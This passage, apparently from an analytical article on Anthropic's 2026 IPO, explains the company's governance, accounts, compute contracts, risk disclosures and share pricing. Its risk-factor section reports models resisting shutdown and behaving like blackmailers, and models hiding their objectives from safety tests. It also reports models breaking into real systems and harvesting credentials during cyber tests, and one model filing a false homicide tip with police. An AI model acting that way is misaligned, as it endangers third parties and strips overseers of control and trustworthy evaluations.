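| More than one class of stock | About 19 percentage points better |
| One class of stock | 2.4 percentage points worse |

Unequal votes haven't stopped technology companies from doing well for their shareholders, but the figures don't show that unequal votes caused the difference. Founders can demand extra votes when investors are eager to buy, and investors are most eager to buy into the companies with the best prospects. A few very large successes can also raise an average a lot. Three years may be too short to test an arrangement whose main risk is that founders stay in control after their judgement has declined.

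Anthropic also differs from most of the companies in that sample, whose founders usually had large stakes and lost money alongside everyone else when they made mistakes. Four Anthropic founders with less than 6% of the company can decide a vote, and their share will shrink as they fulfil their pledges. Ritter's data measure returns to shareholders, so they can't show whether founders with secure control serve the public any better.

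Popular AI objects that the structure concentrates authority over safety, access and acceptable uses in a small group that neither shareholders nor customers can replace. The Trust is meant to answer this objection, and it does have the power to dismiss a chief executive. But that is also the power most likely to provoke the founders and employees into overruling the Trust.

Anthropic could have insulated itself from Wall Street without giving the founders a way around the Trust. It could have let the founders outvote public shareholders on everything except the Trust, and required an independent group, such as a large majority of the outside Class A holders, to approve any change to the Trust's powers. Outside holders might not have defended the mission, but the founders and their staff could not have changed those powers alone.

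### After the founders

Once the founders have left and the Class F share has gone, Class A holders will have the whole general vote and will elect the three directors the founders now choose. The Trust will still elect the majority of directors, and its share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust will then run Anthropic.

The board will also divide into three groups of similar size, with one group elected each year for a three-year term. This arrangement, known as a staggered board, was once a popular defence against hostile takeovers, since a buyer who wins every seat up for election at one annual meeting still doesn't control the board. Large US companies have mostly abandoned it because it makes directors less responsive to shareholders.

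A hostile buyer couldn't win a majority of the board while the Trust keeps its four seats. The staggered terms would matter most if the Trust's share disappeared. A buyer would then have to win at two annual meetings in a row to take four of the seven seats, which would give the board at least a year to find an alternative.

Anthropic has planned for the possibility that someone not committed to its mission acquires the Trust's share. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions. But the new holder would choose most of the directors, and Delaware law gives directors wide freedom to decide what those provisions require.

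## Presenting the accounts

Public shareholders have little say in running Anthropic, but they have a claim on its profits. The accounts in the prospectus were the first full evidence of what that claim might be worth. The largest figure Anthropic reported, a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, was easy to misread. The loss was about five times revenue, but the company's ordinary business brought in more cash than it spent during the same period.

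### Results from 2024 to September 2026

Anthropic's revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Bercea, 2026), a guide to the final prospectus written for the finance site Financer. Its operating loss, the amount by which operating costs exceed revenue, grew from $2.98 billion to $8.06 billion, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), which drew on the leaked draft. In 2026 revenue nearly matched costs. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from these two accounts and from the research firm Sacra. Those for 2026 are unaudited.

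| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Operating result | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.6 | 7.3 | −8.1 | −42.0 |
| First half of 2026 | 16.3 | 8.9 | −0.7 | −80.7 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | −0.6 | −23.3 |

Anthropic lost about $1.7 billion on its operations in the first quarter of 2026 and made a profit in the second. It made a loss again in the third, for two reasons that Rijo quotes from the amended filing. It spent $5.0 billion on computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and it took a $2.0 billion charge for a programme that matches donations. The charge used no cash, and without it Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion that quarter.

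Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using $2 billion in the same months of 2025. The company can have positive cash flow and still make an operating loss because some costs, such as stock pay for staff, take no cash. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, excluded stock pay and other non-cash charges and got an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion for the first half of the year. That figure is a fair guide to whether Anthropic is running out of money, but it overstates the company's profitability because stock awards reduce existing shareholders' share of the company.

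Cash and short-term investments rose from $20.3 billion at the end of 2025 to $131.9 billion at the end of September. Operations supplied about 6% of the increase, and nearly all the rest came from investors.

### How a rising share price makes a loss

Anthropic had raised some money through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. It records the notes as debt and must update their value every quarter. When its shares rise in value, so do the notes, and Anthropic must report the increase as a loss.

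Suppose a small company's shares are worth $10 each, and it borrows $10 million on a note that converts into 1 million shares. It breaks even for the year. Then a new investor buys shares at $50.

Note at the start of the year: 1 million × $10 = $10 million

Note at the end of the year: 1 million × $50 = $50 million

Reported loss: $50 million − $10 million = $40 million

The company's bank balance hasn't changed. When the lender converts the note, the company removes the $50 million debt from its books and gives the lender 1 million shares, so it never pays the $50 million. If the share price had dropped back to $30 before that, the company would have reported the fall as a $20 million gain.

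The $40 million loss measures a cost to the other shareholders, who will have given up $50 million of stock for $10 million in cash, so the loan was expensive in hindsight. But investors who value the company on its fully diluted share count, which includes the shares that notes and options will create, have already allowed for that cost. They would count it twice if they also treated the loss as a cost to the business.

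About $72 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss came from revaluing notes and similar financing. The operating loss was less than $1 billion, and other non-operating items made up the rest. Mowshowitz therefore put "loss" in quotation marks and called the company profitable.

Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, point out that when investors record a gain on such notes, the issuer records a matching charge. Amazon, the clearest case, valued its Anthropic notes at $42.2 billion in April, based on the Series G valuation (Fortune, 2026). If the notes had kept pace with Anthropic's valuation, they would have been worth about $100 billion by the end of May, and that increase alone would explain most of the half-year charge. This estimate is rough because some of the notes may have converted in between.

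The $34 billion charge in the 2025 accounts arose in the same way, as Anthropic's valuation tripled between March and September of that year. OpenAI's accounts have a similar gap between the operating loss, which was $20.9 billion, and the net loss, which was $60.4 billion, on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

These losses should now mostly stop, because notes converted into shares when Anthropic listed. But the company's value rose again between September and the listing, so the fourth quarter will probably include one more large charge. Anthropic's first annual report as a public company could therefore show a net loss larger than the $104 billion reached by September, and headlines about it will probably be as misleading as those about the leaked draft.

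### Who the customers are

Two customers accounted for nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer reached 10%, and the five largest together made up a quarter. Their share had fallen to 21% by the third quarter.

About 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and together they accounted for 74% of revenue. Roughly 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. Anthropic also reported "net revenue retention" of about 900%, which means customers from a year earlier were now spending nine times as much.

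Those customers can cut their spending quickly. Many of the largest have no long-term contract, and 79% of revenue comes from usage charges, which fall as soon as a customer uses Claude less. At the end of September, contracted future revenue was only $13.8 billion, less than one quarter's sales.

Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue came from customers breaking its usage policy or commercial terms. That is about $2 billion in nine months, so stricter enforcement would visibly reduce its revenue.

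### One sale, two revenue figures

Many businesses buy Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon, which keeps part of the price. Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue and the provider's part as a cost, which accountants call gross reporting. Under net reporting, it would count only the part it keeps. Here is one invented sale of $100, with a provider that keeps $20 and $60 of other costs:

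| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Cloud provider's share | −$20 | Already taken out |
| Other costs | −$60 | −$60 |
| Profit | $20 | $20 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 20% | 25% |

The profit is the same, but revenue is a quarter higher under the gross method. The accounting professor Francine McKenna explains in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that the choice depends on who is the "principal" in the sale, meaning who controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic regards itself as the principal. OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales as revenue.

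Comparisons of the two companies' revenue therefore overstate Anthropic's lead, though Anthropic would probably still be ahead if both used the same accounting. In June, its run rate was $47 billion and the other company's was at most $33 billion. Accounting alone could explain that gap only if cloud providers kept 30% of everything Anthropic sells, including its direct sales.

Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) predicted that the gap between Anthropic's run rate and its audited revenue would be the most discussed line in the filing. There was no such gap, because the audited accounts also book cloud sales gross, as Cape Fear Advisors confirmed in *Anthropic, First Read* (2026). Futurum was right that growth would be exceptional on either basis.

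### Computing commitments of $900 billion

Anthropic's October filing left blank the total it had promised to spend on computing, and readers' estimates differed widely. Mowshowitz put it at roughly $800 billion. Tully added up seven contracts worth a total of $630 billion and found that Anthropic could not cancel about 70% of that, or $441 billion. The final prospectus lists a total of $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

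The largest cloud contracts, from Bercea's summary of the final prospectus, are:

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
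| Microsoft | $47.2 billion to $49.2 billion | June 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity never delivered |

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) is the source for the exit terms. The Google and Amazon contracts set minimum amounts, so if Anthropic used only $80 billion of Google's capacity, it would generally still owe Google the other $41.3 billion.

The SpaceXAI figure is closer to a maximum, because Anthropic can cancel early. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of SpaceX, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running in December. If it gave notice as early as the contracts allow, it would be out of them by the end of June 2027 and would have paid less than $22 billion from December onwards. SpaceXAI can cancel on the same terms, so Anthropic can't count on keeping the capacity.

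Anthropic also leases equipment through Broadcom, a chip designer. Those leases came to about $161.2 billion in the leaked draft, more than any of the cloud contracts. The October total left out further capacity using Google's chips, for delivery between 2028 and 2031, which Anthropic expected to cost $125 billion to $150 billion. Unless Anthropic has since moved some of that cost into the $900.9 billion, its plans already exceed $1 trillion.

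The payments stretch to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026):

- $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026.
- $380.9 billion more falls between then and the end of 2030.
- Nearly all of the remaining $449 billion falls between 2031 and 2045.

Anthropic can easily pay for the first year, since it had almost twice that year's cost in cash before the IPO. The next three and a quarter years are much harder to pay for, at about $117 billion a year. That is 1.7 times what Anthropic would earn in a year, before paying staff, at its third-quarter pace.

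In the third quarter, Anthropic earned $1.72 for each dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure. At that ratio, $117 billion of annual compute spending would correspond to about $200 billion in annual revenue, roughly three times the third-quarter pace. After a year in which revenue grew twelvefold, tripling it by 2028 or 2029 looks quite possible, but Anthropic has contracted for the compute before knowing whether it will earn that revenue.

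### Suppliers who lend to Anthropic and own part of it

Some of the companies Anthropic owes this money to also invest in it. Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting preferred shares under an agreement signed in March and offered up to $20 billion more through 2030. Amazon bought about $5 billion of the same shares under an April agreement and offered a further $15 billion. Google and AMD have since paid part of the money they promised by buying shares alongside the IPO.

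Amazon's 14.6% stake is above the 12% limit that Zinner reports in Amazon's agreements, but Amazon can waive that limit. The limit may also count shares that haven't been issued yet, since Amazon's stake is only about 10.6% on a fully diluted basis. Google is still under its own limit of 14.99%.

Amazon also held $6.2 billion of interest-free loans to Anthropic that had not converted into shares by October. When the loans come due, Amazon can choose to recover the money by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements. Amazon is one of Anthropic's main sales channels as well as one of its main suppliers, so this would reduce the cash Anthropic receives from sales.

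Broadcom's arrangement is the most unusual. According to Rijo, it will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion at 9% interest to pay rent on leased equipment. The interest is added to the debt, so Anthropic doesn't have to pay it in cash as it builds up. Each $1 billion borrowed would grow to about $1.54 billion after five years. The loan helps if the chips earn money quickly, but otherwise it is an expensive way to delay paying rent.

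A common worry about such deals is that they are circular. A supplier gives Anthropic money, Anthropic spends it with the supplier, and both appear to do more business than they really do. OpenAI has a similar relationship with Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI that received nearly half of the $34 billion OpenAI spent. Anthropic's supplier financing is too small to explain much of its business. The further financing from Google, Amazon and Broadcom came to $77 billion even before the IPO, when all of it was available, and that was less than 9% of the commitments. Customers and other investors have to cover most of the rest.

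The conditions on the money are a better reason to worry. Google can defer part of its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets, but Anthropic's minimum payments to Google don't fall when its revenue does. In a bad year, Anthropic could lose that financing when it needed it most. Amazon's money becomes available in stages as computing capacity is delivered, so it tends to arrive with larger bills.

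### Paying 22 times revenue

The IPO price can be compared with revenue in the same way as the private rounds. Using the third quarter:

$16.96 billion × 4 = $67.8 billion a year

$1.5 trillion ÷ $67.8 billion ≈ 22

The answer depends heavily on which revenue figure and share count investors use. The $1.5 trillion valuation uses the fully diluted share count. At the IPO price, the shares outstanding after the listing were worth about $1.1 trillion.

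| Measure of annual revenue | At $1.1 trillion | At $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Last twelve months, $35.3 billion | 31 | 43 |
| Third quarter × 4, $67.8 billion | 16 | 22 |
| October run rate, $81 billion | 14 | 19 |

The larger share count is better for most purposes, because most of the extra shares will probably be issued eventually. The bottom row is the fairest comparison with the private rounds, because people also measured those valuations against run rates. On that basis, investors paid a lower multiple at the IPO than in February (27) or May (21).

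A comparison based on profit is more demanding. In August, Fortune (2026) put the average company in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on the exchange, at 34 times its past year's earnings and 25 times its expected earnings. To justify a $1.5 trillion valuation at those multiples, Anthropic would need profits of $44 billion to $60 billion a year. At a 25% profit margin, it would need $176 billion to $240 billion in annual revenue, about as much as it needs to meet its computing commitments.

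### Growth against fixed bills

Optimists point out that Anthropic brought in $2.08 for each dollar of compute and infrastructure by the second quarter of 2026, up from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025. Tully called the operating performance "surprisingly excellent". Relative to its reserves, Anthropic also has very little debt to repay in cash, and it spent only $482 million on equipment and buildings in the first half of the year.

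That last figure will probably rise. Anthropic spent so little because its suppliers buy the chips, but it has begun to buy some itself for data centres that other companies operate. Tully estimates that chips and other equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's cost. If Anthropic buys many of its own chips, its cash flow will look considerably worse, even if the business does just as well.

Kahn (2026) makes the main opposing argument in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, which is that Anthropic's bills are fixed but its customers can leave at any time. If third-quarter revenue had been 20% lower and costs had stayed the same, the operating loss would have been about $4 billion instead of $567 million. Anthropic could survive losses of that size for years on its existing cash, but a 20% shortfall in 2029, with bills three times as high, would be much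 more dangerous.

Growth had already slowed by the time of the IPO. Revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, and the third-quarter increase was also smaller in dollars. Mowshowitz blamed a temporary dip in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to OpenAI's, and expected growth to pick up again. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*, thought OpenAI's consumer business and accelerating revenue might appeal more to investors. OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, whereas Anthropic relies more on businesses that can switch models when a better one comes out.

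October's figures support Mowshowitz so far. The run rate rose by $10 billion that month, from $71 billion to $81 billion, after rising by only about $6 billion in August and September together. One month isn't enough to show whether Anthropic will reach $200 billion a year, but it weakens the argument that demand had already peaked. Kahn's objection is harder to dismiss, because faster growth also encourages Anthropic to sign more contracts that it can't cancel.

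## Telling investors about the dangers of AI

A company selling shares must include a section called "risk factors", which lists the main things that could go wrong. Anthropic's list filled 93 of the 335 pages in its October filing, whereas SpaceX's had filled 38 of more than 250, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Anthropic's list was 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. At a normal speed, Anthropic's list takes more than four hours to read.

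Some of the risks would apply to any company, such as losing key staff, and some concern Anthropic's finances and its unusual share classes. The rest concern what AI might do to people who aren't shareholders.

### Who pays for a false prospectus

Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact on the day it took effect. They can also sue if the company left out a material fact it had to include, or one that readers needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Investors don't have to prove that anyone meant to mislead them.

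Investors can sue the company, everyone who signed the filing, every director and the underwriting banks. The company is liable even for an honest mistake in the filing. Directors and banks can escape liability by showing that they investigated properly and had good reason to believe the filing was accurate, so bankers and lawyers spend weeks checking a prospectus.

Suppose Anthropic had hidden a serious safety failure, the news came out, and the shares fell to $60. Damages generally run from the price the investor paid, but never from more than the offer price:

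$83 − $60 = $23 a share

$23 × 980 million shares = $22.5 billion

Someone who paid $111.50 on the first morning would also recover only $23 a share. Anthropic could reduce the total by proving that something else, such as a general fall in the market, caused part of the drop. Section 11 covers only registered shares, so the companies that bought $26 billion of stock privately would need other grounds to sue.

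Anthropic's directors therefore face much more legal pressure to describe a danger accurately than to do anything about it. They would probably owe no damages under Delaware's balancing duty for releasing a dangerous model without considering the public. But they could owe investors billions if they let the model's failed tests be reported as passed in the prospectus, though insurers usually pay on directors' behalf.

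### Specific claims and vague ones

Courts ignore vague optimism, which lawyers call "puffery", because no reasonable investor relies on it. The first statement below comes from the founders' letter in the filing, and the others are invented.

| Statement | How a court would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| "Anthropic is a deeply values-driven organization" | Too vague to sue over |
| "We test every model for help with bioweapons before release" | A fact, and false if Anthropic released one model untested |
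| "We believe our safeguards are adequate" | An opinion, but misleading if Anthropic didn't hold it or left out serious evidence against it |
| "Our safeguards may fail" | Misleading if they had already failed in a way that mattered to investors |

A company that markets itself on safety makes a larger number of specific statements about safety and gives investors more reason to rely on them. Massey Energy, a coal company, had advertised its commitment to safety and published its injury rates. After an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010, shareholders sued for fraud, arguing that the published rates were false. A federal judge let the case proceed, and it settled for $265 million.

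A warning can also mislead investors if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived a suit against Google's parent, Alphabet, which had told investors that a privacy failure could harm the business but had not mentioned one it had already found. Anthropic's lawyers evidently had this problem in mind. The company wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

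Anthropic told investors that its most capable models had shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. This warning about misuse is also a factual claim about how capable the models are, so it can also serve as a boast. If the company's tests didn't support that claim, someone who bought the shares because the models seemed so powerful could complain.

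Long warnings also help protect a company's optimistic forecasts. Congress gave listed companies a defence for forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but it excluded IPOs. A company going public has to rely on an older doctrine that judges developed, under which specific warnings can stop a forecast from being misleading but a general reminder that the future is uncertain can't.

On the day Anthropic's filing took effect, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accused the company of a disconnect between its "safety" branding and its conduct. A shareholder's lawyer would look for the same disconnect but would have to point to a particular sentence of the prospectus that shows it.

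### What Anthropic said its models might do

According to the passage that attracted the most headlines, people inside and outside Anthropic had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers built or ran it without proper safeguards, and especially if people misused it, weaponized it or gave it a great deal of autonomy.

Anthropic gave three reasons why an AI system might act against its developers' wishes. Its goals might not match what people intended, the developers might have specified its objective wrongly, or it might act to preserve itself. Anthropic warned that in any of these cases the system could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Mills reports a disclosure that AI models, including Anthropic's own, had already behaved in ways resembling blackmail and had tried to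 resist being shut down.

Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Its ability to measure how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions "may decline as a result", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. This may be the most important admission in the risk factors, because nearly every reassurance about a model depends on those measurements, and a model that has learned to hide its objectives could pass the same tests as a safe one.

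The problem gets worse when AI helps to build its successors. Anthropic said that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, "including our safety research". If a model with a hidden flaw helps to write the training code and safety tests for the next model, the flaw could be passed on and the tests might miss it. Human reviewers might miss it too, since Anthropic warned that autonomous work could move too fast for them to keep up.

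Yet Anthropic can't easily give up this way of working. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, its core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that AI improves AI with less and less human help, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Investors are therefore paying in part for a process that is among the worst dangers Anthropic lists.

The company was less definite about what safety would cost. In a draft prospectus leaked in September, Anthropic said that the returns on safety spending were unclear and that it had to keep releasing models to stay competitive, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). In the public filing, it added that capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Neither passage gives an amount,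 so investors can tell that safety might reduce profits, but not whether Anthropic would give up $1 billion for it or $100 billion.

Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI accident. Shareholders would lose their investment, but the law wouldn't make them pay more. If the damage exceeded everything Anthropic owned, the victims would bear the rest.

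### What had already happened

Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, a model found a password and used it to gain administrator access. It then collected more passwords and similar credentials, changed system settings and looked at an individual's personal information.

Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. If that is right, the models were following instructions to break into computers but broke into the wrong ones. A better-designed test would have prevented the incidents, and they provide little evidence about whether a model would turn against its developers. They are still alarming, because a model that is good at its task can do real damage without bad intentions.

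The "no evidence" statement is also a reassuring claim that a court can check. If an internal report from before 18 November had found signs of evasion, investors could use it against the company. The statement is only as reliable as Anthropic's search for evidence, and Anthropic had warned that its models were getting better at hiding their objectives.

In a stranger incident on 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a homicide to Philadelphia's police through a website for tips about unsolved murders. Anthropic reported the incident on 9 October, in a review of its models' unintended actions on real websites. The police marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm, but they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

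The delay matters more to investors than the tip. Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and its mistake was easy to recognise once someone looked, yet the company took nearly three months to disclose it. Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This makes a repeat during tests less likely but doesn't help customers who give Claude access to the internet.

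Those customers also create a legal risk. Anthropic warned in the draft prospectus that autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, could expose it to large and unpredictable claims, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. If an agent working for a financial adviser sold the wrong client's shares, the adviser's contract with Anthropic might limit what the adviser could claim, but the client would not have signed that contract. Courts have not settled whether the adviser, the software company or Anthropic should pay. Such a case is plausible because Anthropic was expanding its products for financial advisers when it filed, as Almazora (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*.

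### The dispute with Washington

Anthropic has already lost government business by refusing to sell its models for some military uses. It would not allow the Pentagon to use them for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said all federal agencies had been told to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon also designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems.

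Anthropic challenged the government in two separate cases, one in California and one in Washington, with conflicting results. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation. That ruling did not replace the August one, because it was not an appeal from it. By the time Anthropic filed its prospectus, it had asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Full appeals courts rarely agree to rehear cases, so it was reasonable for investors to assume that the designation would last.

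Anthropic warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whoever wins. Customers might delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. This indirect damage could easily exceed the lost federal sales, because Pentagon contractors may not want to depend on a supplier the Pentagon has called a risk.

The filing covers several other disputes and possible disputes, listed by Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*:

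- The Commerce Department could bring back export controls.
- The Federal Trade Commission has an open inquiry.
- The White House has a framework for AI models before their release.
- Competition regulators could examine the deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom.

Anthropic also said its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Officials might enforce rules against it that they don't enforce against its competitors, treat it worse in government contracts, or refuse visas to its staff. The filing doesn't name Trump, who had mocked Dario Amodei as a "perfect little angel" in September. But Amodei took questions beside the president at the White House on 29 September, after a meeting about AI.

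Anthropic told investors that it had supported political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expected to continue. This disclosure is useful in a public-benefit corporation's prospectus because someone who bought shares after reading it would find it hard to argue later that Anthropic had concealed how its advocacy could hurt the business.

### How to read the warnings

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger because it wanted to sound like a normal company as well as one with a grand mission. The prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most problems with AI behaviour as ordinary business problems, and understates how much the company would sacrifice for safety.

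Statements by people at Anthropic support this. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, said publicly that the chance was above 10% within the next decade. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* describes a researcher's claim that the company believes AI "could kill all humans" in that time.

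| Subject | In the prospectus | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | "Concerns have been raised", including inside Anthropic | A chance of 10% to 25%, according to Amodei |
| AI acting on its own | "There is a risk", in a passage that gives no date | In September, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet |
| AI's benefits | "We believe" AI is among the most consequential technologies in history | The same words on Anthropic's website for the IPO |

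Anthropic stated the benefits of AI as its own belief but attributed the worst danger to unnamed people with concerns. The law did not require this difference, because "we believe" would have marked either statement as an opinion, and a sincere, well-founded opinion carries little legal risk.

Still, there are innocent explanations for the milder tone. In January, long before the filing, Amodei (2026) had argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* against "doomerism" and sensational language, while insisting that people face the danger "squarely and without illusions". Human extinction also matters little to someone choosing between investments, since it would make all of them worthless. A warning about a lawsuit over a cyberattack is much more useful to investors. Securities law therefore gave Anthropic much more reason to write at length about smaller disasters than about extinction.

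The opposite accusation is that AI companies exaggerate the dangers for their own benefit. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes three versions. Talk of danger might make the product sound powerful, distract people from present harms such as plagiarism, or persuade governments to ban smaller competitors. Alexander replies that independent experts are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. The companies' leaders also gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote.

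That is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but a sincere warning can still make a product sound impressive. The prospectus is a better answer to the accusation because it uses milder language than Anthropic's chief executive uses in public. A company using fear to sell shares would presumably have shown buyers its most frightening claims. The Information also reported that the researcher's warning could complicate the IPO, which would be unlikely if the warning were meant to sell shares.

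The warnings may simply be there because lawyers write risk factors to prevent lawsuits. Finance professor Jay Ritter pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) also attributes the warning to securities law. Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, used 50,400 words in its own filing, so the length of Anthropic's is less unusual than the comparison with Meta suggests.

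This explanation accounts for most of the length and nearly all of the style, including the constant reminders that something "could adversely affect" the business, but the contents still aren't routine. SpaceX, which also owns an AI developer, used only 38 pages, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) called Anthropic's disclosures unusually exhaustive. Lawyers may have decided how to describe the model that stole passwords, but the incident did happen.

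These warnings were all written for prospective shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus for the public, just as the railway manias led to the first kind for investors. The objection is especially awkward for Anthropic because its directors must consider the people the company affects. Investors can decline to buy the shares and can lose only what they paid, but a hospital patient can't opt out of a cyberattack. Anthropic's public benefit report is the closest thing to this second prospectus, but the company chooses the standards for the report, and section 11 does not apply to the report.

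## Pricing and selling the shares

On 10 November Anthropic offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Eight days later, despite 93 pages of disclosed risks, investors bought 980 million at $83.

### How the banks found a price

An underwriter is a bank that buys the new shares from the company and immediately resells them to investors. Anthropic used 22 of them, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. During the roadshow the banks collect provisional orders from large funds, which name the number of shares they want and often the most they would pay. Bankers call this list of orders the book. Here is an invented one for a small company with 10 million shares to sell:

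| Price | Shares investors would buy |
|---|---|
| $18 | 50 million |
| $20 | 30 million |
| $22 | 16 million |
| $24 | 10 million |
| $26 | 6 million |

The banks could sell every share at $24, but they would probably choose a price nearer $22. Funds that expect to receive only part of an order tend to ask for more shares than they want, so the order book overstates demand. The banks also want some investors to receive fewer shares than they want, so that they buy more on the exchange. A fund that reveals how much it likes the company helps the banks raise the price, so it expects a discount in return.

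The banks have reasons to price the shares low. They do business with the funds regularly but take a company public only once. Their fee also rises only slightly with the price. Anthropic expected fees and expenses to take less than 1% of the $117.6 billion it raised in total, leaving it about $117 billion. Pricing each share a dollar higher would have brought Anthropic nearly $1 billion more and the banks at most roughly $10 million more.

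At $74, the middle of the range, the original offer would have raised $61 billion. The final terms raised a third more:

980 million × $83 = $81.3 billion

Anthropic both raised its share price and sold more shares, as a company can when investors have ordered all the shares on offer. Strong demand pushed the price well above expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

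Some investors stayed out. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer of the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes". The billionaire investor Ken Fisher advised people to think twice about buying in the IPO or just after it, because better chances to buy often come later.

### Where the money went

The underwriters also exercised in full their option to buy another 147 million shares from Anthropic at the offer price. That purchase and a private sale on the same terms brought the total to almost $120 billion.

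| Part of the sale | Shares | Amount | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares in the offering | 956.4 million | $79.4 billion | Anthropic |
| Existing holders' shares | 23.6 million | $2.0 billion | The sellers |
| The underwriters' option | 147.0 million | $12.2 billion | Anthropic |
| Private sale to partners | 313.3 million | $26.0 billion | Anthropic |
| Total | 1,440.3 million | $119.5 billion | |

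The original 980 million shares made up 5.4% of the company's fully diluted valuation of $1.5 trillion. Including the shares sold under the option, the public bought about 6% of the company.

An option like this one helps steady the price. The banks sell 15% more shares than the company has issued, which leaves them owing shares to their customers. If the price drops below the offer price, they buy the missing shares on the exchange, which supports the price. If the price rises, they buy them from the company instead. Anthropic's shares were above $83 when the sale closed on 20 November, and by then the banks had bought all 147 million extra shares from the company. They therefore no longer needed to buy shares on the exchange when the price fell below $83 four days later.

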